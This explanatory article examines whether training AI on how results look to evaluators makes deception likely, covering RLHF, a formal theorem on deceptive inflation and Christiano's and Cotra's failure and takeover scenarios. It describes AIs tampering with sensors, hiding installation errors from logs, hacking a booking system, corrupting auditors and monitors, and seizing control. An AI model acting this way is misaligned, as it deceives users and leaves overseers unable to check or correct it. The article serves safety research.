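# Does training an AI on how its results look make deception the default outcome?

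## What does it mean to train an AI on how its results look?

Developers train most modern AI systems partly by having them attempt tasks. An evaluator, which may be a person, a suite of software tests or another AI model, scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The evaluator usually sees only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues give an example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). When ChatGPT looked something up online in 2024, users did not see the material it had read, but they still clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those clicks.

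Training an AI on how its results look means rewarding it for how good those results look to the evaluator. Much of the time this is harmless, because the easiest way to make work look good is to do it well. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, argue that this stops being true once tasks are hard and training is strong. They argue that the AI will then, by default, learn to make its results look better than they are.

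### How a score becomes a behavior

Training produces a policy, which is what the system does in each situation it may meet. Reinforcement learning starts with a poor policy, lets the system act, adds up the reward it earns, and shifts the policy toward whatever earned more. This works well when someone can write the reward down, as in Go, where the rules determine who won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which nobody has a comparable formula. Using a simple formula for such tasks often yields behavior that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it.

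Christiano and colleagues scaled up an older idea, learning the reward from people's choices. Their policy acts in a simulator, and from time to time a person compares two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the policy trains to get higher scores from the reward model. These steps run at the same time, so the person keeps seeing new behavior. The method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

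The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting the model means changing its numbers until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, to allow for carelessness. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but when every rater makes a mistake in the same direction, the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

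Using a second network, the reward model, saves human labor. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip.

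The recipe for language models has the same parts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with instruction tuning, which teaches the model by example, and with reinforcement learning on "verifiable" rewards, where a program checks the answer. That program is also an evaluator, and it checks only what its author wrote it to check. Lambert calls the RLHF reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and for that reason developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version.

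### True value, judgment and prediction

The *state* is what is really the case, and the *observation* is the part of it that reaches the evaluator. In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the evaluator forms a belief about what may have happened based on the observation, then scores the result by its average value under that belief. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a course of events $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to $s$ after observing $o$, the score is $\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$.

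In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives an example of how far a user's judgment of a result can be from the truth. A user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that has none left. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

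Suppose an honest booking is worth 10 to the user, a stolen one −10, and a plain "sorry, they're full" 0. If the user thinks that one reservation in a hundred involves a theft, they will score any reservation they see at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. A stolen reservation therefore scores 9.8, though its true value is −10. The honest answer scores 0 and is worth 0, so training on these scores strongly favors theft. It would favor theft as long as the user thought that fewer than half of such reservations were stolen. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define a policy's evaluation error as its average observed score minus its average true score. A policy that always steals the table has an error of 19.8. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy and how the world responds to it would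 make no such error on average, but they call that case unrealistic.

The reward model only estimates what the evaluator would say, so it can introduce errors of its own. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong and gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. This happened because the reward model was out of date, not because raters had mistaken the behavior for good play. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

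More feedback would not help the restaurant's other customer. A user who cannot see the hack will approve of the result no matter how often the developer asks, and a more accurate reward model will only copy that mistake more faithfully. The argument about deception concerns this gap between the truth and the user's judgment. A user may also misjudge how advice will work out after the conversation ends, but that is a forecasting error, which *RLHS* (2025) treats as a separate problem.

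### The robot hand of 2017

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the same project, describes the classic early case, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp items. Instead, the robot moved its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the evaluators as if it were holding the object.

In the terms above, the state was a hand that held nothing, and the observation was a flat picture in which the hand and object overlapped. Success and failure differed only in depth, which is hard to judge from a flat picture. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate distance.

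This example is thin evidence, since the post spends only a few sentences on it and does not report how often the behavior occurred. Still, it shows that the mechanism requires only a blind spot, a score, and a search for whatever scores well. The system did not need to understand cameras or people. The problem was easy to fix because somebody noticed it and because people can easily judge the task once they get a better view. Neither condition is guaranteed for a large piece of software or a long research report.

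### Deception without intent

On the traditional view, the hand deceived no one, because deception requires an intention to make somebody believe a falsehood, and few people would say the hand had intentions. To avoid this issue, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". Lang and colleagues adopt the same definition. The hand meets it, since it systematically gave its evaluators a false belief and learned to do so because that belief earned it reward.

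Older definitions of deception rely on intention, while this one relies largely on the word "systematic." Park and colleagues argue that the false beliefs in the cases they collected are hard to dismiss as coincidence because they fit whatever outcome training promoted. A later survey with the same main title, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), draws on theories of animal signaling to identify observable marks of deception: the misleading signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. A chatbot meets that test if it has learned to invent citations because raters reward them, but not if it invents one merely because it lacks the real one.

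The survey's formal definition, however, assumes more than its prose does. It compares the receiver's belief with the *signaler's* belief, which presupposes that the signaler has one. Lang and colleagues compare the evaluator's estimate with the actual value of what happened, so their version requires no assumptions about the AI's internal states.

A training algorithm strengthens behavior that scored well, whatever produced it, so if false appearances score well, it strengthens those. This is one kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. Reward hacking need not mislead anybody. Dragan imagines a model that puts emojis in everything because raters liked a few of them, which would be annoying but easy to see.

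How dangerous the result is depends partly on what the system knows. Dragan argues that a system that does not know people would object to its behavior will not try to hide it, so overseers get plenty of chances to correct it. A system that can predict the objection, and whose training target rewards the behavior anyway, has an incentive to hide it. She also thinks that a model clever enough to find elaborate schemes will usually know that people would not want them. The effect-based definition covers both the hand's accidental illusion and deliberate concealment, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

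### The argument in five steps

With these terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. The evaluator sees only part of the state.
2. Some policies score well by changing only what the evaluator sees.
3. Optimization finds high-scoring policies, and stronger optimization finds higher-scoring ones.
4. On hard enough tasks, the high-scoring policies include deceptive ones.
5. So deception is the expected result, unless something prevents it.

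Few people would dispute step 1 for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions with software tools. Li and colleagues observe that evaluators judge such agents mainly on the final outcome and do not check the actions that produced it or their side effects. The robot hand is an example of step 2. Step 3 describes the purpose of optimization, although real training is always limited, and penalties for drifting from the starting model limit it further.

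The argument depends mostly on step 4. When a task is easy, an honest policy can already earn top marks, so faking can't improve its score. But if the task is too hard to do reliably, an honest policy will sometimes visibly fail, while a policy that controls appearances can look successful every time. The thought experiment of an AI that guards a diamond in front of a camera illustrates this, and Lang and colleagues prove a related formal result.

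Step 4 also does not establish the conclusion, because training may not arrive at a deceptive policy even though such policies are among the high scorers. A model that learned honesty on tasks people can check might stay honest on tasks they cannot. Training would then settle on an honest policy and never reach the deceptive ones that would score higher. Anyone who gives this reply denies step 3 for the tasks people cannot check, which are the cases that matter.

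Researchers who work on scalable oversight, meaning methods to keep evaluation reliable when the work is too hard for an unaided evaluator to judge, deny step 4. If an AI-written critique lets a person spot the hole in a convincing but flawed proof, faking the proof loses its advantage even though the task is as hard as before.

Richer feedback addresses step 1. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many partial observations, which are easy to get, with some full ones, which are harder to get, or letting the evaluator question the policy about the parts of the state that matter. They also suggest modeling what the evaluator believes and correcting for it, which leaves the blind spot in place but tries to stop it from distorting the reward. Dragan calls asking the model "really promising", but her 2024 example shows why she does not rely on it yet. When the prompt asked for a yes or no with an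 explanation, a model rejected the idea of making people merely think they were happy, but it accepted the idea when the prompt asked for only a yes or no.

The remaining reply is that deception is eventually discovered. A stolen table comes to light when the other party arrives at the restaurant, so a developer who waits until after dinner to score the booking won't reward the theft. This denies step 2, at least over a long enough period. *RLHS* lends some support to this reply when it argues that alignment requires attention to what happens to users after they act on an AI's answer. But the evaluator also learns about later outcomes through observations, and if the system can influence those, the original problem is only delayed.

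## How do the failure stories and the guarded-diamond example reach deception?

Much of the argument that training on appearances leads to deception comes from Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. He later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. Between 2018 and 2021 he described several imaginary AI systems, and eventually an imaginary economy, in which people reward what looks good to them and end up deceived. These are thought experiments and contain no data. They make different assumptions, and Christiano did not consider them all equally likely.

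### Changing the picture instead of the world

Christiano published the earliest of the failure stories in March 2018. He called the system it describes a benchmark because a safer AI would have to perform about as well. Otherwise, competition would push people to use the unsafe one despite the risk.

The benchmark has three parts, which train side by side. A prediction model learns what the system's sensors will show after a given series of actions. A reward model learns what score people would give to those actions and predicted observations. A planner then searches through many series of actions, roughly as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves, and picks those with the highest predicted score.

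People who can follow an AI's plan can object to any step they dislike. Christiano expects that as the AI improves, the reasons for many of its actions will become too complicated for people to follow. They will then have to judge a plan by whether its results look good through the sensors.

A system can make its sensors show good results by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors. In a passage that the researcher Carl Shulman quotes in the comments on *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that controlling what reaches the sensors will be much easier, because sensor inputs are subject to far fewer constraints than the world is. For instance, a system could make a polluted river look clean by changing one number on a gauge, while cleaning the river would require dealing with every farm and factory upstream.

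If people notice that a plan tampers with a sensor, they give it a low score and the planner drops it. The search therefore favors tampering that people miss, because those plans keep their high scores. Christiano's examples are an AI that cooperates with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, and an AI that puts a copy of itself on another server to help arrange the attack. He thinks such plans would be very hard to detect even if the AI were only about as clever as a person.

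People could instead score whether they are still in control and decide later what is good. Christiano doubts this would help, because people can at best tell whether they appear and feel in control. A system could score well by giving them that impression while keeping the real control for itself.

His comparison of constraints is plausible, but it does not settle how often an AI would fake a result instead of achieving it. Even if there are many more ways to fake the result, faking may still be less likely because the task is easy or the sensor is well protected. Christiano had in mind a planner strong enough to outcompete people decisively, and the argument is much weaker for a system that can't find a way to tamper with the sensor.

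### From one machine to a society

A year later, Christiano's *What failure looks like* applied the idea to society as a whole. Part I, "You get what you measure", describes a slower decline than the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably not follow that stereotype, at least if AI progress was gradual enough for many people to be using AI by the time it happened.

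His main example is a vote. Anyone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, or model Bob's behavior and search for whatever will persuade him. Both methods work because the result is easy to measure soon afterwards. But nobody can learn by trial and error alone to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, so the helper has to understand the question.

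Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and raising someone's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources. In each pair, the first goal is easier to measure and concerns an observation, while the second concerns the state behind it. Institutions already favor easily measured goals. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies, and that human reasoning will become weak by comparison. Eventually, he argues, powerful optimization for easily measured goals will decide where society goes, whatever people intended.

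Only some of these failures involve deception. A police force that lowers reported crime by making complaints hard to file misleads the public. But an AI that keeps someone contented with trivial entertainment may raise their reported satisfaction without misleading them about anything. Part I makes a broad claim about measurement, and deception is one of several ways a measure can fail to serve its purpose.

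That breadth makes the claim hard to test. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* starts from confusion about why the story in Part I is likely enough to worry about. It raises three objections but calls none of them decisive. One is that a problem that grows gradually should show up well before AI matches general human ability. Machine learning is already widely used, so how capable do systems have to be before anyone notices?

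Another objection is that machine learning will help with some goals more than others for many reasons, and ease of measurement may not be the important one. For example, a country's GDP is easy to measure, but it yields at most a few hundred data points to learn from. This narrows the claim, since an AI can learn to game a measure by trial and error only if it gets results often and soon. Christiano partly allows for this when he writes about goals that are easy to measure "over short time periods". His answer on timing is weaker, because he does not specify in Part I the level of capability at which the drift should become visible.

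In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano imagined someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen, and they can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. He expected that people would not push back very hard, so the world would "gradually drift off the rails".

In the same interview, he guessed that failing to align AI (to make it try to do what people want) makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. If he knew people would get alignment as wrong as possible, he would put the loss close to 100%.

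### Punishing fraud until no one reports any

In 2021 Christiano also wrote a story about a society that does push back. In it, AI runs factories, shipping and construction, chooses investments, and helps design weapons. At first people understand what is happening. Then things speed up, and they can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another or whether an argument for an investment makes sense, so they judge by results. Shareholders get paid, products sell, bank balances rise, and the country's cities come through elaborate war games unharmed.

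Some of these results turn out to be fake:

- A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client can't get it out.
- A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and its excellent quarterly report corresponds to no actual revenue.
- In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything appears to be fine.

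People fix these problems fairly easily. They heavily penalize an AI when its fraud comes to light, train on the corrected figures when someone corrects an audit, and use satellites to check what the city's communications show. The AI systems learn to treat a good number today as an early sign of the real goal, which includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year.

This is an improvement, but the training still rewards a good record. Suppose a system gains 5 points from a fraud and loses 100 if people discover it. The fraud raises its expected score if the chance of discovery is below 5%. If the penalty rises to 1,000, the chance must be below 0.5%. Heavier penalties remove the incentive for many frauds, but not for the ones people are least likely to discover.

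People in the story also watch more closely. They audit the auditors, record the auditors' offices and email, and install so many cameras that nobody can quietly tamper with one. The extra sensors work for a long time. Many people are already scared, because the economy is speeding up and they understand less and less of it. They could still shut everything down, but no country wants to do so alone and become militarily irrelevant. Life also seems to be getting better for everyone. Later, when untraceable drones threaten to make theft and kidnapping easy, new rules and more surveillance make the attacks traceable and no longer profitable.

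However, AI builds more and more of this oversight. Machines manufacture and install the sensors, run the communications network, and maintain the systems that should stop anyone from raising a private army. People can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI that was rewarded in training for an absence of trouble. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but a watchdog can always come up with something frightening, and people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones. Some auditors always report no problem, while others always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people understand.

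By then people have grown numb to the warnings and can't control events. They are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, and most have resigned themselves to seeing where it leads.

The machines avoid visible disasters because those would have appeared in the forecasts. The failure that does happen leaves no trace in any report, so everything is perfect by the standard that training gave the machines. They plant weaknesses in the sensors, disrupt communications, and destroy some sensors too quickly for anyone to detect. They seize data centers and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill people who try to intervene.

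One reader asked Christiano why no AI would give the plan away, since an inspector that exposed it ought to earn a large reward. He replied that people would have to be unable to recognize the plan as bad even after someone had pointed out every catch in it, perhaps because it relied on machines whose behavior they could not work out. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than what he expects by default. He took no firm view on whether the AIs would need to coordinate to produce the same outcome. They compete with each other constantly, but many of them would do well in a world where people are deluded, so they would tend to bring that world about.

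In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales. Those percentiles measure how far the story departs from his expectations, not its overall probability, and he did not offer it as a forecast.

Christiano thought another of the story's least realistic assumptions was that every AI in it keeps aiming at what its training rewarded, which is making things look good to people in hindsight. A real system might pick up some other goal and behave well in training only so that it can gain power later. He thought this would usually lead to failure at an earlier stage. Such a system wouldn't need to corrupt any sensors, as long as it could prevent people from fixing the problem.

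### A diamond in front of a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and many devices that can detect and stop thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the devices, so an AI operates them.

This AI works much like the 2018 benchmark. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries them out. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for a plan that leads to a highly rated video. People can follow some plans step by step, but many are too complicated, so they have to rely on the video for those.

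If $P(v \mid a)$ is the predicted probability that plan $a$ leads to video $v$, and $r(v)$ is the rating that people give the video, the plan's score is

$$S(a) = \sum_v P(v \mid a)\, r(v)$$

The formula has no term for whether the diamond is there. One plan might keep the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it. Both plans produce the same video and get the same score, so the score gives no basis for choosing the one that saves the diamond.

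On a hard task, a fake may score higher than the best real attempt. Suppose a video of the diamond in its place is rated 1 and a video of an empty pedestal is rated 0. If the best real defense stops a skilled thief 90% of the time, it averages 0.9. If a fake picture works 99% of the time, it averages 0.99, and the search picks the fake. Against a clumsy thief whom the defense always stops, the fake has no advantage.

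RLHF adjusts a language model's policy directly, so the model does not usually search through plans like this. The tie still occurs, because the model's score also depends only on what the evaluator observes.

Like OpenAI's robot hand, the SmartVault can deceive people without wanting to. Unlike the hand, it contains the information that the raters lack, since the predictor must somehow represent a thief's tampering to predict that the camera will show a diamond because of it. The researchers want to get that information out, and they consider training the model to answer questions about the room. But the model might learn to say what a person would conclude from the video instead of what it has worked out to be true, and those answers would sound right in every case that people can check.

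Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault "a simplified caricature", although they expect the difficulty to emerge as models become more powerful. Their method is deliberately pessimistic. A "builder" proposes a way to train the AI, and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation in which it would fail. Any consistent and physically possible situation is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely. This standard makes sense for researchers who want a method that works even in the worst case, but it means the example can show that this kind of training allows deception, not how often deception would result.

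The owner could avoid the problem by not using an AI that picks incomprehensible plans based on how good their predicted results look. Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may be so effective that somebody builds them anyway.

### Would people catch the early attempts?

A planner that compares a vast number of plans before acting could produce a perfect fake on its first attempt, but a system that learns from its own attempts may have to start with clumsy fakes, which people can catch and punish.

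In the 2019 comments, Shulman complained that Christiano's post misled readers about how the story ends. A writer at Vox, for example, had taken Part I to mean that people would become irrelevant but not extinct. Shulman thought badly aligned AI would end up in control of military force that people could not overcome. Christiano agreed there had been a miscommunication, but he thought people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for instance by having the systems choose actions they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable.

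Shulman then quoted the 2018 benchmark text, where Christiano had explained how such a system could take control of the camera. He asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build one.

Christiano replied that the earlier text described a problem, not the outcome he considered most likely. He expected people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he expected them to avoid the most overt failures, such as compromised sensors and killing, for a long time. He argued that most plausible ways to corrupt a sensor go through intermediate stages that leave hints. A weaker AI could recognize those hints, so the attempt would earn a low reward. He thought this protection would eventually break down, but quite late. By a long time he meant "subjective time", and he acknowledged that the period might look brief to an onlooker because so much would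 happen so quickly.

Shulman thought this middle course was unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to align other AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

Christiano's reply is a good reason to doubt that training leads quickly to gross sensor tampering. It depends on early attempts being clumsy enough to catch, and on the system learning from the penalties to leave sensors alone. In his own 2021 story, the machines instead learn from the penalties to avoid whatever people would later recognize as fraud.

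Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the SmartVault example, took up the same issue in a 2022 report whose title gives its conclusion: *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. In the appendices, published on Cold Takes, she discusses whether Alex would manipulate its reward blatantly.

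She contrasts blatant manipulation with softer ways of playing to human biases. People may keep rewarding the softer ways because they may not recognize them as bad even when looking straight at them. Blatant manipulation would frighten people much more. Alex would probably understand that if people discovered it later, they would probably give it a large negative reward, start a larger retraining project, or both.

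Alex may manipulate the reward anyway if it has come to care about maximizing its reward in the short term, but it may hold back if it cares about something longer-term. Cotra adds that, depending on Magma's security, Alex may rarely get the chance, and that more ordinary ways to raise its reward may consistently be easier. So a developer who never sees blatant tampering in training can't conclude that the model is honest, since it may have lacked an opportunity, found an easier way to score, or had a reason to wait.

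## Can it be proved that such training favors misleading the evaluator?

Christiano's stories and the SmartVault show how a fake could outscore an honest result, but thought experiments can't prove when this must happen. A theorem by Lang and colleagues partly answers that question. If the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't actually the best one, then compared with the best one, it must make the evaluator overestimate its results by more, give up real value so that the evaluator underestimates them by less, or both. Only the extra overestimation fits the definition of deception, so the theorem can hold without anyone being deceived. It also doesn't show how often the two policies differ.

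### What training recovers from the feedback

In the model, an AI acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step it sees the full state of the world and picks an action, which leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. Each state has a reward that stands for everything the evaluator cares about. A run is a sequence of states $s$, and its return $G(s)$ is the sum of the rewards of those states. The true value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its average return over the runs it produces.

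As before, the evaluator sees only the observations $O(s)$ from a run $s$, and scores the run by its expected return under their belief about which run took place. This score is the run's apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$. A policy's apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, is the average apparent return of its runs. The belief can be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one.

The evaluator compares pairs of runs, and the chance that they prefer one depends only on the difference in apparent return, through the formula Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. A learner can use that formula to work backwards from the evaluator's choices to the difference. If the evaluator picks one run 73% of the time, that run's apparent return must be about one point higher than the other's. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can work out every apparent return up to an added constant,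 which doesn't affect which policy ranks highest.

The learner recovers the true returns this way if the evaluator sees everything. Otherwise, it recovers the apparent returns, treats them as the true ones, and so favors the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. The same holds for direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

This evaluator is better than any real one, apart from random noise in their choices. They know what they value, compute averages correctly, and are limited only by what they can't see. Lang and colleagues therefore call the assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad.

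### The proof

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

At most one of these is above zero for any run, so $E^+(s) - E^-(s)$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)$. Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives

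$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

In words, apparent value is true value plus average overestimation minus average underestimation.

Now let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is really best and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ one that looks best, and suppose that $\pi^*$ does not also look best and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is not also really best. Writing out the equation for both policies and subtracting gives

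$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better but is worse. So at least one bracket on the left must be positive, which means that overestimation went up, underestimation went down, or both.

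Lang and colleagues use *deceptive inflation* for when a policy raises both the overestimation error and its own apparent value, and *overjustification* for when a policy lowers the underestimation error but also lowers true value. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed about that work, but the student makes less progress.

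The proof is an accounting argument that uses no facts about neural networks, or even about AI. It would apply equally to an employee whose manager reads only their reports. The theorem is therefore very general, but it can't show on its own that any particular AI will deceive anyone. That depends on whether the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best.

### When hiding an error pays

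In one example, an agent has to install drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the card. The user sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points, and a failed one subtracts 5.

The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers are in place, just as it would if the agent had not attempted the installation. A hidden failure is $r$ points worse for the user than a visible one.

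Let $h$ be the user's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $-4 - r$, so such a log looks worth

$$(1-h)\cdot 1 + h\,(-4-r) = 1 - h(5+r)$$

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that $r = 1$. The agent's options after installing the drivers are then worth:

| Action | True value | Apparent value | At 50% suspicion | At 90% suspicion |
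|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | $1 - 6h$ | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with the normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | $6 - 3h$ | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The normal installation has the highest true value. At 50% suspicion, though, hiding errors looks best by one point, so training favors it. The user overestimates this policy by 1.5 points on average and doesn't overestimate the honest one, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation. Li and colleagues restate the theorem as a bound, under which a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true value. Here, hiding errors loses 0.5 points in true value and gains 1.5 from evaluation error.

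A successful installation gets the same score either way, so hiding errors matters only when the installation fails. A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding it therefore pays as long as $1 - h(5+r) > -4$, which means

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is about 83%. A user who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still, on average, reward the agent for concealing it, because the silent log might have an innocent explanation, unlike an error message. The threshold falls to 50% if the user's extra penalty for concealment is 5 points, and to 20% if it is 20. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold.

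Lang and colleagues also ran the training with a simulated user, varying the suspicion and the penalty. The agent switched from hiding errors to using the normal log exactly where the formula predicts. This checks the algebra more than it tests the real world, because the simulated user followed the model perfectly, the learner received the exact probability of every choice, and there were only 28 pairs of runs to compare.

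### Paying to be believed

In the same example, making users more suspicious can do harm. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, because trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average with the normal log and −3.4 with errors hidden. But at 90% suspicion, stopping looks worth −4.4, because the user assumes that the short log conceals a failure. Hiding errors looks worth about −2.9, and the normal installation looks best, at −2.5. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show the user that it isn't hiding an attempt.

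This is overjustification, because the agent has done something useless to make the user's estimate perfectly accurate. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, hiding errors looks better than stopping at any level of suspicion, since at worst it produces the same log as stopping and at best it produces a success.

In another example, the agent does something that merely annoys the user to convince them that it succeeded. It has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. The normal log shows only errors, so it looks the same whether NumPy installs successfully or the agent stops after Python. The agent can request a detailed log that proves NumPy was installed, but the user prefers not to read it.

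Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success scores 5 points higher, a success with the detailed log scores $5 - r$ higher, and a failure scores 1 point lower. If success and failure are equally likely and $r = 1$ again, the quiet installation averages 2 points more than stopping, and the detailed one 1.5 more.

The option that looks best depends on trust, meaning the probability the user gives to a successful quiet installation when the log doesn't mention NumPy. At 10% trust, the quiet installation looks worth −0.25, stopping 0.5 and the detailed installation 1.5, so training favors the detailed installation. At 90% trust, the quiet installation looks worth 1.75, stopping 4.5 and the detailed installation 1.5, so training favors an agent that stops without trying to install NumPy and lets the user assume it was installed.

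The agent's choice switches at 30% trust, but it is wrong on both sides of that threshold because the quiet installation never looks best. At best, the quiet installation leaves the same log as stopping, and it also risks a visible failure. In the simulations, the agent also mostly followed this prediction, except in four settings where it chose the detailed log although the theory predicted it would skip NumPy.

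Lang and colleagues show that the evaluator can't always solve the problem by answering the comparisons strategically instead of honestly, either. Imagine that a real repair and a cosmetic one look identical once finished, but the real repair carries a small risk of a visible breakdown. No pattern of answers would single out the real repair. If the evaluator favors the finished look, training selects the cosmetic repair, because it never visibly breaks down. If the evaluator favors the breakdown, training selects whatever causes one directly.

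### What the theorem leaves open

In both examples, the policy that looks best is deliberately not the one that is best, and the theorem applies only in such cases. If the honest policy also looks best, training on appearances favors it, as happens in the CUDA example when the odds are even and suspicion is above 83%.

Overestimation by itself also doesn't show that an agent has chosen badly. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which training picks the best available action and the evaluator still overestimates it, because its result looks the same as a better outcome that the agent could not reliably reach. In another case, the chosen action is better than it looks but is still the wrong one, because the best action looks the same as a disastrous one. An audit can therefore find inflated ratings without establishing that the AI should have acted differently.

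Some of what the theorem counts as deceptive inflation is also very different from sensor tampering. The agent that skips NumPy does not change a log or make a claim, but it benefits from trust the user already had. In another example, the agent starts some runs in a bad position by chance, and training favors passing up a reward so that the evaluator can't tell where it started. These behaviors and sensor tampering can all produce false beliefs, and the formal definition does not distinguish between them.

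For the ideal reasoner mentioned earlier, who knows the policy, apparent value equals true value. In the CUDA example, a user who knows that the agent always hides errors will read a silent log as a failure. Their suspicion is then 100%, and the apparent value of hiding errors drops from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Real evaluators move some way toward this knowledge as they gain experience with a system. The theorem doesn't account for that, because it keeps the evaluator's belief fixed while the policy changes.

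The theorem also assumes that the same run always produces the same observations. The accounting doesn't need this assumption, but inferring apparent returns from feedback does. If the observations are partly random, the recorded choices average over different observations, and inverting the choice formula no longer gives the average apparent return. Deception can still be rewarded when sensors are noisy, but showing what training learns in that case would require a separate argument.

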